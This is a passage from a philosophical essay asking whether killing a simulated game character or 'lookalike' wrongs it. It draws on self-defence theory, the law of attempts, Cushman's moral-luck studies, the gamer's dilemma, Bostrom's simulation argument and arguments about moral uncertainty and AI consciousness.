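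It doesn't quite take us as far as Day's End. Many philosophers add that Dignitary knew there was some chance of a mistake and took it. It didn't occur to the man flipping his light switch that he might be risking anybody's life, nor should it have. The player falls somewhere between the two, depending on the game. In a world where some characters are known to be conscious, he is like Dignitary, with excellent evidence and a small chance of doing something terrible. Somebody playing a thirty-year-old game with forty lines of dialogue is more like the man flipping the switch.

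On Bolinger's view, Dahlia doesn't wrong Alex because he gave her a conventional signal of aggression. If everyone used their own judgement about when to strike first, the danger would be spread unfairly, since trigger-happy people would be safer and those they distrusted would suffer. A fairer practice lets people rely on certain signals when they can't reasonably get better evidence. It must be public knowledge that giving the signal makes a person vulnerable, and everyone must normally be able to avoid giving it without undue burden. Following a woman down an alley at night is easy to avoid. *Reasonable mistakes and regulative norms* (Bolinger 2017) describes a real case in which a shop clerk, Edmund Joubran, shot a robber dead and the police then found that the robber's gun was a toy.

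Statistics about a group aren't enough to show that one of its members has lost his right not to be harmed. In another of Bolinger's cases, a woman at a cash machine tasers a black man who has run in from the rain and is reaching for his wallet. Even if her evidence about local crime made it likely that he was a mugger, that wouldn't explain how he lost this right, because he can't avoid belonging to the group the evidence describes.

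The conscious guard is in a worse position than any of these people. The player's evidence may be a statistic about guards, that 99% of the figures on castle walls are scripted, and the guard didn't choose his repetitive dialogue or stiff walk. Nothing he did could count as giving up his right. Bolinger's argument can't prove that he had the right to begin with, since she assumes that rights are fact-relative. But it removes the most tempting reason to think that a reasonable mistake would cancel the right.

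A case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan comes still closer. The harmless twin of a notorious murderer is driving in a storm when his car breaks down, and he knocks at the nearest house for help. The authorities have warned the resident that the murderer is in the area and attacks on sight, so the resident lunges at the twin with a knife. As Christie (2022) explains in *Mortal Mistakes*, the philosopher Jonathan Quong thinks that the resident has made himself liable to defensive harm, meaning that the twin wouldn't wrong him by fighting back. The resident's act is permissible on his evidence only because the evidence indicates that the twin has lost a right, which he hasn't. Quong thinks that people who treat others as lacking rights go out on a "moral limb", and that it is reasonable for them to bear the consequences if they are wrong.

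The player treats the guard as having no rights, since his shot is permissible on his evidence only because that evidence indicates that the guard has none. In Quong's view, a careful driver whose car skids is different, because driving is permissible on her evidence even though pedestrians keep all their rights. The guard could therefore shoot back without wronging the player, and doing so would be even easier to justify if the player were a visitor who, if shot, would only wake up in his own bed.

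This verdict assumes that the guard has a right against the player, which other work by Quong makes less certain. In *The morality of defensive harm*, which contains symposium abstracts by Quong and Helen Frowe, Quong rejects the view that rights against harm depend on what will in fact happen and ties them to what we can reasonably demand of others. Frowe understands him to mean that if someone's evidence makes a demand unreasonable, nobody can have the corresponding claim against him. The guard's silent demand might be unreasonable given the player's evidence. Frowe rejects Quong's account and thinks that a person may defend herself against someone whose evidence justifies harming her when the facts don't.

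Christie defends the rival view that only culpable people are liable to defensive harm. In one of his examples, Albert turns a trolley to kill Betty because he hates her. Albert ignores evidence that this will save five other people, who turn out not to have been in danger. His evidence would have permitted the act even if Betty had all her rights, so he isn't liable under Quong's formula. Christie finds that absurd, and the case does suggest that liability depends partly on the attacker's state of mind.

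If Christie is right, the innocent player may not be liable after all. McMahan describes a view of this type, on which violence against someone who isn't culpable is unjustified, though a blameless mistake may excuse it. But whether the guard may kill the player is a different question from whether the player violates the guard's right by killing him. If a surgeon removes the wrong kidney because of a laboratory mix-up, the patient has good grounds for complaint, and these don't depend on whether he may kill her.

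The alley case needs the opposite comparison, because the character there appears to the killer to have a right that it doesn't have. Suppose Dahlia tasers a harmless-looking stranger for fun, unaware that he was about to stab her. If people lose their rights by attacking, and not by appearing to attack, he had no right not to be tasered and so has no complaint against her, even though she behaved vilely.

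### Who is wronged

The strongest evidence, from Alishan, Plum and the man at the light switch, favours the view that what one being owes another depends on the facts, even if what people ought to do depends on their evidence. Here are the verdicts for the four cases set out at the beginning.

| Case | If rights follow the facts | If rights follow the killer's evidence | Best verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
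| **Known person** | Wronged | Wronged | Wronged |
| **Hidden person** | Wronged | Not wronged | Wronged, though the killer may be blameless |
| **Hidden program** | Not wronged | Wronged, if rights don't require moral status | Not wronged |
| **Known program** | Not wronged | Not wronged | Not wronged |

If the stranger in the alley was conscious and wanted to live, he belongs in the first row, and his killer wronged him. The killer was mistaken only about how the stranger was made, and that, like the stranger's blood group, has no bearing on what the killer owed him.

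The hidden person is the most doubtful of the four cases. The guard had a right that the player not kill him, and the player infringed it without doing anything he should have known to avoid. Some people will want to reserve "wronged" for cases in which the victim has something to resent, and they could say that the player infringed the guard's right but didn't wrong him. The choice matters little, provided they agree that the guard was entitled to his life and that the player has something to answer for if he ever learns the truth. The claim that the victim was wronged is weakest for freak accidents. If a player pressed a key to open a door and a fault in the code killed a conscious villager on the far side of the map, it would be hard to say more than that the villager suffered something he had a claim not to suffer.

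If the stranger was a lookalike, the man wronged nobody in the alley. He had strong reason to put the knife down, but if he had a duty to do so, he didn't owe it to the stranger. In ordinary play, the player doesn't even have misleading evidence of a victim, so he wrongs nobody either when he kills a guard he knows is scripted.

In an intermediate case, a script might give a simulated stranger a man's face and conversation, while his mind is only something like a mouse's. The killer would then wrong him by hurting him, but perhaps not by killing him painlessly.

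The killer can't find out whether he has wronged somebody, because the conscious stranger and the lookalike give him the same evidence. He could kill the stranger on Monday and the lookalike on Tuesday, in the same way and with the same intentions, and have wronged somebody only on Monday.

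## If the character could not be wronged, was the killing still wrong?

Nobody who learned about both killings would feel safer with the man on Tuesday evening than on Monday evening. Tuesday's victim was a lookalike, so the man wronged nobody in the alley, but it's hard to believe he did nothing worse than damage scenery. An objectivist will say that the killing wasn't wrong but that he is very much to blame for it. On the evidence-relative view, it was wrong, though he didn't owe it to anyone to hold back. Since the victim lost nothing, both verdicts need an explanation that doesn't depend on the victim's loss.

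Even if the character could not be wronged, the killing may still have been wrong for any of four reasons. The man meant to kill a person, and given his evidence, he was almost certain to do so. His act also expressed contempt for people, and it reflected his character and may have made it worse.

### Meaning to kill and risking it

The man in the alley both intended to kill a person and risked doing so. The two usually go together, but either can occur without the other. Suppose a farmhand convinces himself, for no good reason, that the scarecrow he walks past every day is a neighbour he hates, and shoots it. He meant to kill a person, though his evidence showed that nobody was in danger. Now suppose another man decides, against all the evidence, that everyone on his street is a robot, and stabs the postman, who happens to be one. He didn't mean to kill a person, but he took an enormous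 risk of doing so.

Some philosophers doubt that an intention can make an act wrong. Judith Thomson argued in other work that someone deciding what he may do should consider what he would be doing to other people, not his own motives. Appealing to the risk avoids this objection, because the man only had to look at the stranger to see why he shouldn't stab him. The risk therefore better explains why he ought to have put the knife down, while his intention better explains why he seems so much worse than a driver who takes a blind bend too fast, hoping that nobody is there.

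### A dead man and a suitcase of snuff

Courts face a similar problem when someone sets out to commit a crime that the facts make impossible. In December 1973, Melvin Dlugash spent a night drinking in Brooklyn with Joe Bush and Michael Geller. Dlugash told the police that Geller kept asking Bush for rent money, and that Bush eventually shot Geller three times. A few minutes later, Dlugash fired about five shots into Geller's head and face. He said that Geller already looked dead, but the medical witnesses couldn't tell whether Geller was still alive when Dlugash fired.

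A jury convicted Dlugash of murder. In *People v Dlugash* (1977), the judges of the New York Court of Appeals agreed with a lower court that this verdict couldn't stand, because the prosecution hadn't proved that Geller was still alive, and "Man dies but once." But they held that Dlugash could be guilty of attempted murder. Under New York's penal law, impossibility is no defence to attempt if the crime would have been possible had the facts been as the defendant believed. The judges reasoned that the jury must have found that Dlugash believed Geller was alive, since it convicted him of murder. They sent the case back, and that October the Appellate Division, in *People v. Dlugash* (1977), found the evidence sufficient for attempted murder.

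Earlier American courts distinguished between legal and factual impossibility. Defendants who shot a stuffed deer out of season, thinking it was alive, had not attempted a crime, because shooting a stuffed deer is legal. A man who fired into the room where his target usually slept had attempted murder, although the target was elsewhere in the house and one bullet hit his pillow. Killing a lookalike resembles both cases. The man who killed the lookalike hit what he aimed at, but it was the wrong kind of thing, like the deer. He was also trying to end a human life, like the man who fired into the bedroom. Under the modern statute, a court doesn't need to choose between the two comparisons.

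England took longer to reach the same position. Under section 1 of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, a person can be guilty of an attempt even if the facts make the offence impossible, and a court must judge their intention as if the facts had been as they believed. In *Anderton v Ryan* (1985), the House of Lords nevertheless ruled in favour of a woman who had bought a video recorder believing it was stolen, though there was no evidence that it was. Lord Bridge considered her purchase "objectively innocent". He worried about convicting people like the man in an old example who tries to steal an umbrella from a stand without realising it's his own.

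The House of Lords changed its mind a year later, in *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986). Shivpuri had agreed, for £1,000, to receive a suitcase of smuggled drugs and distribute them. He believed the packages contained heroin or cannabis, but they contained snuff or something equally harmless. Lord Bridge upheld his conviction and admitted that his own earlier decision had been wrong. He now thought the idea of objective innocence was useless here, because every failed attempt is innocent if we ignore what the person was trying to do. He gave the example of a man who plunges a knife into his own bolster, a long pillow. The man is guilty of attempted murder if he thinks the bolster is his enemy and means to kill him, but he has committed no crime if he knows it's a bolster.

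If we replace the bolster with a lookalike, the first man is the killer in the alley and the second is a player who knows what he is stabbing. But we can't learn from the law whether either man acted morally wrongly. The Lords interpreted the same section in opposite ways within about a year, and whether it was wrong to buy a suspiciously cheap video recorder presumably didn't change in that time. Criminal courts also have purposes other than judging morality. The New York judges asked whether a failed criminal is dangerous enough to society to deserve punishment. England's Law Commission accepted that the man with the umbrella would in theory be guilty of attempted theft, but expected that nobody would bother to prosecute him.

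The law of attempts also focuses on what the defendant believed and intended, so it can leave out the risk he took. Dlugash would not have been guilty of attempted murder if the jury had accepted that he thought Geller was dead. But he hadn't checked for a pulse, and doctors testified that a man with Geller's chest wounds might live for five or ten minutes. Firing five bullets into the head of a friend who may still be alive is a dreadful risk to take, even if the shooter believes the friend is dead.

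The law might treat the man in the alley too simply in one respect. Murder is the killing of a human being, and a court might decide that no simulated character is one. It could then convict him of attempted murder for both killings, even though someone who wanted to live died on Monday.

### What people call wrong and what they punish

Most people's moral judgements seem to follow a similar pattern. In *Crime and punishment* (2008), the Harvard psychologist Fiery Cushman asked volunteers on a website to judge short stories. In one, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions varied in whether she expected the heat to burn her partner's hand, whether she wanted to cause the burn, and whether it happened. Cushman wrote all eight combinations for each of eight settings, making 64 stories, and each volunteer read eight. Separate groups of 160 people rated how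 wrong the behaviour was, how permissible it was, how much blame the person deserved, or how much punishment the person deserved.

The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained. The remainder came from interactions between the factors and from error.

| Question | What she believed | What she wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
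| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Cushman's volunteers paid almost no attention to the outcome when they judged wrongness, and considerably more when they judged blame. This is awkward for objectivists such as Moore and Graham, who use the facts to decide whether an act was wrong and the agent's state of mind to decide whether she is to blame. Objectivists can answer that a majority may be mistaken, or that people who rate how wrong Jenny's "behaviour" was are partly rating Jenny. The results don't establish the evidence-relative view either, because the stories varied what the agent believed, not what she had good reason to believe.

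In a third experiment, the partner always got burned, but in some versions by a different piece of hot metal. Oddly, volunteers blamed Jenny less for trying to burn her partner when something else did it than when the partner escaped unhurt. Cushman tested this again with a story about a runner, Brown, who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad in the mistaken belief that they will kill him. In one version, the rival is fine. In the other, he dies because the salad happens to contain hazelnuts, to which he is allergic. Of 200 people who read each version, 19.5% thought that Brown deserved no prison time when the rival was fine, and 34.5% when the hazelnuts killed him. In a second sample of 100 people per version, the figures were 16% and 45%. (As printed, the story at one point gives the allergy to Brown instead of his rival, which may have confused some readers.)

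Cushman explains this by proposing that people judge in two ways. They look for whoever caused a harm, and they separately ask what the agent was thinking. If they decide that the hazelnuts caused the harm, some people never consider Brown's state of mind.

Later work supports the main finding, though these studies did not simply repeat the original experiments. The Brown Daily Herald's *Study examines development of perception of morality* (2013) reports that, in a study by Cushman and others, older children gave more weight to intentions when judging whether a character was naughty than when deciding whether to punish him. In a registered report, where researchers commit to their methods before collecting data, Kupfer found that intent had a large effect on how wrong people thought it was to do disgusting things, such as serve contaminated food. A review by Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental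 states*, still cites the 2008 experiments as evidence that people put mental states first when they judge wrongness.

Someone who kills a lookalike is like Jenny in the case where she wants and expects to burn her partner but doesn't succeed. If the pattern holds, most people would think Tuesday's killing about as wrong as Monday's but would punish it somewhat less. This is only a guess, because the intended victims in Cushman's examples are all real people.

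### Is he as bad as a murderer?

Whether Tuesday's killer should get the lighter punishment is an example of what philosophers call the problem of moral luck. People seem to deserve blame only for what they control, yet we often blame them more when things turn out badly. Cushman illustrates this with two drunk drivers in Massachusetts. Hal skids into a tree and can expect a $250 fine. Peter, who drove just as badly, skids into a girl playing in the snow and faces at least two and a half years in prison.

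The man in the alley did even less to earn his good luck than Hal did. Hal at least had some chance of missing people, since most of the roadside was empty. The man had no reason to think he might be stabbing something that wasn't a person, and he carried out every step of his plan.

For such cases, Zimmerman suggests separating how much someone is to blame from how many things he is to blame for. The man is to blame for a death on Monday but not on Tuesday, because nobody died on Tuesday. But he made the same choice for the same reasons both times, so he is equally blameworthy as a person. This seems right, and it also explains why the two killings have different aftermaths. After Monday's killing, the man has a victim to answer for and perhaps a grieving family to compensate. If he learns that nobody died on Tuesday, he can be relieved, but he can't be proud of himself.

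We should be careful with the intuition that Peter is guiltier than Hal, because outcomes can badly distort our judgements of blame. In Cushman's hazelnut case, some people let a poisoner off because his rival happened to die of something else, though that hardly makes the poisoner any better. We therefore shouldn't rely on such judgements to show that Tuesday's killer is less guilty. A state may still have good reasons to punish him less, such as encouraging would-be killers to stop after a failed attempt.

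### The player who knows

The case is different if the player knows that the character is a program with no experiences and nothing to lose. He doesn't intend to kill a person, and he doesn't risk doing so. If conscious villagers love the character, he may wrong them by taking away their friend, just as he would by burning down their church. If nobody else is affected, any objection to the killing has to be based on what it expresses or what it does to him.

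Immanuel Kant made an argument of the second type about animals. He thought that we have no duties to them, only indirect duties concerning them, which are really duties to human beings. In his lectures on ethics, he says that a man who has his dog shot because it is too old to work breaks no duty to the dog, but damages the kindness in himself that he ought to show to other people. Most people now think Kant was wrong about dogs, because a dog can suffer. His argument suits the lookalike better, since there is nobody there to owe anything to.

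The indirect-duty argument depends on whether killing lookalikes makes people crueller. The nearest evidence comes from violent video games. John Tillson, in *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?*, cites a 2017 review for the American Psychological Association that found consistent harmful effects on players' social behaviour and thinking, but too few studies of whether the games lead to actual violence. Ordinary game characters are also much less like people than a lookalike is. Someone who got used to ignoring a lookalike's pleas might find it easier to ignore a person's, or he might become very good at telling the two apart. An indirect duty would also not apply to a player with perfect self-control, or to one alone on a desert island.

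The philosopher Matthew McCormick, drawing on Aristotle, thinks that such a player still harms himself, because taking part in simulated cruelty erodes the virtue that people need to flourish. Tillson replies that we don't owe it to ourselves to become perfect, so McCormick needs to show that the damage is serious. It's also unclear what virtue requires here, since a kind person notices when a situation calls for kindness, and it isn't obvious that a situation with nobody in it ever does.

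### The gamer's dilemma

So far it might seem that the knowing player does nothing wrong unless the game changes him. The philosopher Morgan Luck showed in 2009 that this conclusion is harder to accept than it looks. He later put his "gamer's dilemma", as Tillson reports it, in the form of three statements that are each plausible but can't all be true:

1. A player may murder a character in a game.
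2. Murdering a character in a game and molesting a child character in one don't differ in any way that matters morally.
3. A player may not molest a child character in a game.

Millions of people commit virtual murders without hesitation, and they can defend this by pointing out that nobody gets hurt. The same defence applies to the other case.

Most replies deny the second statement. Christopher Bartel, for example, argued that virtual child molestation is a form of child pornography, whereas virtual murder isn't a form of murder. Tillson answers that if no child is involved in making the images, we still have to ask what is wrong with that sort of pornography that isn't wrong with virtual murder.

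Luck and Bartel have since addressed lookalikes more directly in *The Robo-Barbie Dilemma* (Luck, Montefiore and Bartel, 2025), which defines "artificial moral patients" as things that people have successfully made to resemble moral patients but that aren't moral patients. Their examples are ChatGPT, sex dolls, social robots and non-player characters, and they consider whether work on the gamer's dilemma can help us decide how to treat such things. Lookalikes fit this definition but conscious NPCs don't, whatever their designers intended, so we have to know that a character has no moral status before we can call it an artificial moral patient.

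### Does it insult anyone?

Tillson's own solution is to deny the first statement. He argues that simulating wrongdoing is always "pro tanto" wrong, meaning there is a moral objection to it that other considerations might outweigh. He uses "simulating" to mean directing a character's actions through an interactive system, so watching a film or reading a novel doesn't count. The objection doesn't depend on the player's motives or any effect on the player's behaviour.

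Tillson's main example is a brilliant schoolboy, the Devious Super Geek, who builds detailed virtual models of you and your classmates and does terrible things to them without your ever finding out. Tillson thinks the boy has still wronged you by disrespecting you, just as people wrong someone when they ridicule him behind his back. He then makes the case gradually less personal. The boy might swap programs with a friend, so that each abuses models of the other's classmates, or he might model people neither of them has met. He might even invent his victims, but make them members of real groups, such as homeless people or immigrants. Tillson finds all of these cases objectionable. He concludes that mistreating an imaginary human being disrespects actual human beings, and that mistreating imaginary aliens or zombies disrespects persons or sentient beings in general.

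If this is correct, the knowing player wrongs everyone in the broad category to which the character appears to belong, though not the character itself. By correlativity, each member of that category would have a right that he not play.

The first step of the argument is convincing, but the last one isn't. Tillson relies on the principle that we shouldn't do things that other people have a significant interest in us not doing, if we can avoid them with little sacrifice. You may well have such an interest in what your classmate does with his model of you, and you could reasonably be angry about it. But an invented guard on a castle wall isn't a model of anyone, and it's hard to see what interest several billion strangers have in his fate. A computer chess game in which the pieces are little soldiers also seems to fit Tillson's definition of simulating a killing.

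The invented homeless man falls somewhere in between. A game that invites players to beat up homeless people for fun carries a message about actual homeless people, who have good reason to resent it. Stephanie Patridge defends a narrower view of this sort, that some games contain images whose meaning targets particular groups, such as women or minorities, and that anyone with a proper sense of our shared moral world will recognise this. Her view explains what is wrong with such games without condemning every player who shoots a guard. It might also help with the gamer's dilemma, if virtual child molestation treats actual children as sexual objects but ordinary virtual murder doesn't treat any actual person as fit for killing.

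Tillson can reply that we find virtual murder harmless only because we grew up with it. He may be right, but he admits that an opponent can likewise explain away our disgust at virtual child molestation as the product of a taboo. He also accepts the strange result that it's pro tanto wrong to shoot German soldiers in a game about the Second World War, even if the Allies were justified in shooting real ones, because the player isn't saving anyone from the Nazis. He does allow soldiers and police to simulate killing in training, since national defence easily outweighs the disrespect.

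In *Why be Moral in a Virtual World?*, McMillan and King discuss virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people control the characters on both sides of an interaction. They argue that killing a character there isn't the same kind of act as killing a person, but that some virtual acts, such as rape, can still be immoral because of their psychological effects and the attitudes they express. In such a world, a real person controls the victim and can feel insulted. When a player kills a lookalike in private, there is no one to feel insulted unless the lookalike represents someone.

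### Why he wants to

We may still learn something about the knowing player's character from his reasons for killing. One player shoots the guard only because the guard is between him and the treasure. Another isn't interested in scripted guards and pays extra for a lookalike that begs convincingly, because he wants an experience as close to murder as he can get without hurting anyone. People would be right to feel uneasy about him, and he might be right to feel uneasy about himself. But it doesn't follow that he does wrong, any more than someone does wrong by enjoying a cruel daydream. If he chooses lookalikes because he would never hurt a person, that is also part of his character.

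So once the player knows the character cannot be wronged, his intention and the risk no longer count against him. The objection from disrespect applies when the character represents a real person or group, and the objection from the player's moral character depends on what he enjoys and how the habit affects him. Neither objection makes him nearly as bad as the man in the alley.

The qualification "once the player knows" matters a great deal, though. The player can be about as sure as anyone ever is that a shopkeeper who repeats four lines isn't conscious. But a lookalike behaves just as a conscious being would, so he probably has only the designers' word that it isn't one. If the designers could be mistaken, he is taking some risk of killing a person, even if he sincerely believes the lookalike isn't conscious.

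## Should the chance that other people are simulated weaken what one owes them?

The designers have told the player who kills lookalikes that the lookalikes have no minds. A man in what seems to be an ordinary city would have no designers to ask. He might have read that worlds like his may often be simulations, and that whoever runs them may not bother to give everyone a mind. He might then wonder whether he owes a stranger a little less than he used to think, even though he has no special evidence about that stranger.

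### The simulation argument

The best-known argument for suspecting that we are simulated comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, assumes that a computer would be conscious if it replicated the workings of a human brain in enough detail. He estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² every second. A civilisation with such computers could run our history over and over again. He concludes that at least one of three things is true:

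1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive long enough to build such computers.
2. Almost none of the survivors run many simulations of their ancestors.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations that survive, *q* the fraction of survivors that want to run these simulations, and *n* the average number of simulations each interested civilisation runs. The simulated share of all people like us is then *pqn* / (*pqn* + 1). If 1% of civilisations survive, 1% of survivors are interested, and each interested civilisation runs a million simulations, then *pqn* is 100 and about 99% of people like us are simulated.

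The argument doesn't show which of the three is true. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* reports that Bostrom has put the chance that we are simulated at about 20% and Chalmers at about 25%, but defends the second possibility. Simulated people might run simulations of their own, and enough layers would exhaust the computers at the bottom. A civilisation that might be simulated would therefore be afraid to start, in case whoever was running it switched it off. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks simulation scenarios deserve hardly any credence to begin with, because we shouldn't posit more layers of reality than we need to.

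Even if the man in the city believes that he is almost certainly simulated, this belief changes little about what he owes anyone.

### Simulated people and shadow-people

The man can't plead that the stranger is "only" simulated, because he, like any inhabitant of a simulation, is simulated too. Bostrom compares being simulated to carrying a stretch of "junk DNA" that has no noticeable effects, in order to explain how confident we should be that we are simulated. Nobody would think he owed his neighbour less because they both carried that DNA.

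Dainton (2002), in *Innocence Lost*, considers whether a simulated life is worth less than a real one. He is mostly concerned with whether it would be wrong to create simulated people, not with what they owe each other. But he argues that if they make their own choices and share their world with others who do the same, it's hard to see why the lack of a material environment they could never detect should make their lives much less valuable. If he is right, killing one of them takes away about as much as killing anyone else. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, adds that most of our ordinary beliefs would be true in a perfect simulation, so the man could be right that the stranger has a sister and a bad knee.

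It would matter if the stranger had no experiences. Bostrom mentions "selective" simulations, which contain only one real mind or a small group of them. Everybody else would be a "shadow-person", simulated just well enough that the real minds noticed nothing odd. He is not sure that this is possible, or that it would save the simulators much computing power. But on views that base moral status on experience, a shadow-person would have no moral status, and the man would owe him nothing.

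In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), the American economist Robin Hanson argues that if you might be living in a simulation, then, other things being equal, "you should care less about others". He imagines that somebody in the future has ordered a simulated party for the turn of the millennium. The program simulates the building and perhaps a few people visible from it. If the guest goes for a walk, the program may delete the party and fill the street with new people. A partygoer who knew this would have less reason to help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation would not include Ethiopia. Some people in a crowd might be very simple programs that wiggle and mumble "peas and carrots", as film extras supposedly once did.

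Hanson uses "should" to mean whatever satisfies the usual human preferences, which include wanting other people to live long and avoid pain, so his advice is not a claim about duty. He assumes that we care less about fake people than about real ones. The advice therefore depends on some people being fake, and it gives the man no reason to care less about a simulated stranger who can suffer.

One of Hanson's points does apply to real minds. If many simulations end early, the stranger may have less time left than he expects, so killing him may deprive him of less. But the same is true of a patient with a week to live, and we don't think a nurse may kill the patient for that reason. The chance of an early end would matter more to a promise to repay a loan in thirty years.

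Other writers on simulation are unimpressed by Hanson's list of recommendations, which also includes being entertaining and keeping famous people happy. Dainton suspects that anyone who tried to follow it would become "so obnoxious as to hasten one's end". He thinks it would clearly be wrong to act without thought for the consequences, since we can't be certain that we are simulated and simulations could take many forms. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, calls Hanson's considerations "quite weak" and recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to other people and animals.

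In his original paper, Bostrom suggests a selfish reason to behave well. If nobody can be sure of living at the bottom layer, everyone has to consider that simulators might reward or punish their actions. This might deter the man from using his knife, but it has nothing to do with what he owes the stranger. It would deter him equally well if the stranger were a shadow and the simulators merely disliked violence.

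### How likely are shadow-people?

A simulation with one mind would take far less computing power than a full one, so single-mind simulations might be far more common. Even so, most simulated people could live in full simulations, because each of those contains so many people. Bostrom therefore counts minds instead of simulations. He takes a full simulation of human history to contain about 100 billion people. If there are *r* single-mind simulations for each full one, the share of simulated minds that live alone is *r* / (*r* + 100 billion).

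| Single-mind simulations for each full one | Share of simulated minds that live alone |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 billion | About 1 in 100 |
| 100 billion | 1 in 2 |

Even if lonely simulations outnumber full ones by a thousand to one, a simulated person with no other evidence should put the chance that he is alone at about one in 100 million.

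Chalmers makes a similar calculation about "tiny" simulations, such as one that contains only him, thinking about philosophy in his room for a few minutes. Even if there were a million of these for every simulation of billions of people, he would give them only about a thousandth of his credence in being simulated. But he admits that he doesn't know the real ratio, and allows at least a one-in-ten chance that if we are simulated, the simulation is a small one, in which much of what we care about doesn't exist. Multiplying this by the 25% chance that we are simulated gives a 2.5% chance that we are in a small simulation. Someone who gives £100 to a famine appeal might then reduce the gift's expected good by 2.5%, which gives them little reason to keep the money.

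A small simulation also needn't contain any shadow-people. It might cover one city, with a real mind in everyone who lives there and nothing beyond the city limits. Shadow-people are also hardest to fake in close encounters, which matter most for killing. Chalmers points out that if he remembers a long conversation with a friend, something must have produced the friend's side of it, and a crude model would be easy to detect. The simulators could use an advanced language model, but he isn't convinced that one could behave convincingly like a human without being conscious. Hanson's mumbling extras are at the edge of the crowd, whereas the stranger is close enough to stab and is asking the man what he wants.

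Bostrom's arithmetic is less reassuring about simulations that are only partly populated. Suppose that for every full simulation of 100 billion people there is a "thin" one of the same size, in which only 10 billion have minds and the rest are shadows. One in eleven simulated minds then lives in a thin simulation, where nine in ten of the others are shadows. For a simulated person who knows nothing else, the chance that a given stranger is a shadow is 1/11 × 9/10, or about 8%. With ten thin simulations for every full one, the chance would be 45%. We have no evidence that anyone runs thin simulations, but counting minds doesn't make them negligible the way it does lonely simulations.

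Dainton describes another possibility that Bostrom's comparison leaves out. People in the future might take short trips into the past through controlled hallucinations, believing during each trip that they belong to the period. He counts these trips in days. Six billion people lived just over two trillion days between them in 2002, and future tourists might simulate as many again. By my reckoning, ten billion people could do this by each spending one day a year in 2002 for about 220 years. Some trips would be shared, but in others the tourist would be the only subject, and everyone he met would only appear to be one.

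However, such a tourist may not be able to do anything to anyone. Dainton distinguishes active simulations, where people make their own choices, from passive ones, where the program has fixed every decision in advance. He thinks nobody can really share a passive simulation, because the people in it couldn't affect one another. What the man concludes about the stranger can affect what happens only if he is in an active simulation or in no simulation, so he can ignore passive ones when he decides what to do.

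The man might also argue that most simulations won't contain any minds. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, expects more large social simulations without conscious minds than with them, even if simulated minds come to outnumber human beings. But the man knows that he is conscious, so he can't be living in a simulation without minds. If the program produced his mind, it can produce minds, and the stranger, who behaves much as he does, probably has one too. A visitor can't give this reply, because his experiences come from a brain outside the simulation and so aren't evidence about whether the program can produce minds.

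### A 1% chance of killing someone

None of these figures comes close to justifying confidence that the stranger is a shadow. *1% Skepticism* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) defends having about 99% confidence in the ordinary view of the world and about 1% in some radically sceptical alternative. Even if the man assigned that entire 1% to the idea that other people have no minds, killing the stranger would still mean a 99% chance of killing a person.

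He might say that a 99% chance isn't knowledge. *Epistemological Solipsism as a Route to External World Skepticism* discusses the view that I don't know that other minds exist, because other people could appear sentient without having any mental life. Perhaps that's true, but not knowing whether people have minds no more excuses harming them than not knowing whether a gun is loaded excuses firing it at someone.

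Suppose the man now becomes 99% confident that the stranger has no moral status. Killing him still carries a 1% risk of killing a person. It is like picking one of a hundred guns at random, knowing that one is loaded, and firing it at somebody. If the stranger would have had 40 years left, the expected loss is 0.01 × 40 years, or nearly five months of a person's life. The man would need an extremely good reason to impose that loss, and neither curiosity nor a bad temper is good enough.

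The risk may be higher, because there are two ways to be wrong about moral status. *What are the odds?*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, distinguishes factual uncertainty about whether something has a feature from moral uncertainty about whether that feature is the one that matters. The man may be 99% sure that the stranger has no experiences and still give a 5% chance to the view that a being with plans and principles matters even without experiences. If the stranger seems to have plans and principles, the chance that he has moral status is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%.

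If the man kills a hundred such strangers, his chance of killing at least one person depends on whether his doubts about them are independent. If each stranger separately has a 1% chance of being a person, he has a 63% chance of killing at least one. If his only doubt is about what sort of simulation he lives in, the strangers are either all people or all shadows, so he has a 99% chance of killing nobody and a 1% chance of killing a hundred people. Doubts about simulation are mostly of this all-or-nothing kind, but the expected number of deaths is one in both cases.

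If what people owe one another depends on the facts, as Alishan's case suggested, the stranger has either a full right not to be killed or none, rather than 1% of a right. The man's doubts change how much weight he should give to the possibility that the right exists. This can matter when he can't avoid a loss. If a fire threatens both the stranger and a woman he is sure is a person, he has good reason to save her first. But he can't use the same doubts to excuse an unnecessary killing.

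### When does a chance become too small to count?

The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long reason similarly about AI systems. They argue that we have a duty to give at least some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. For the sake of argument, they count a chance of at least one in a thousand as non-negligible, though they think the threshold should be much lower. Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously* describes a later report that also appeals to a non-negligible chance.

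Sebo and Long's figure for AI systems comes from a list of things that consciousness might require, such as a biological brain, a body or self-awareness. For each one, they estimate the chance that it is both necessary for consciousness and missing from every AI system in 2030. If there were ten such requirements, each with an even chance of ruling out AI consciousness, the chance that some AI system is conscious in 2030 would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Sebo and Long use less uniform numbers, but they get a similar result from assumptions they consider too pessimistic. The calculation treats the requirements as independent, which they admit is very likely false.

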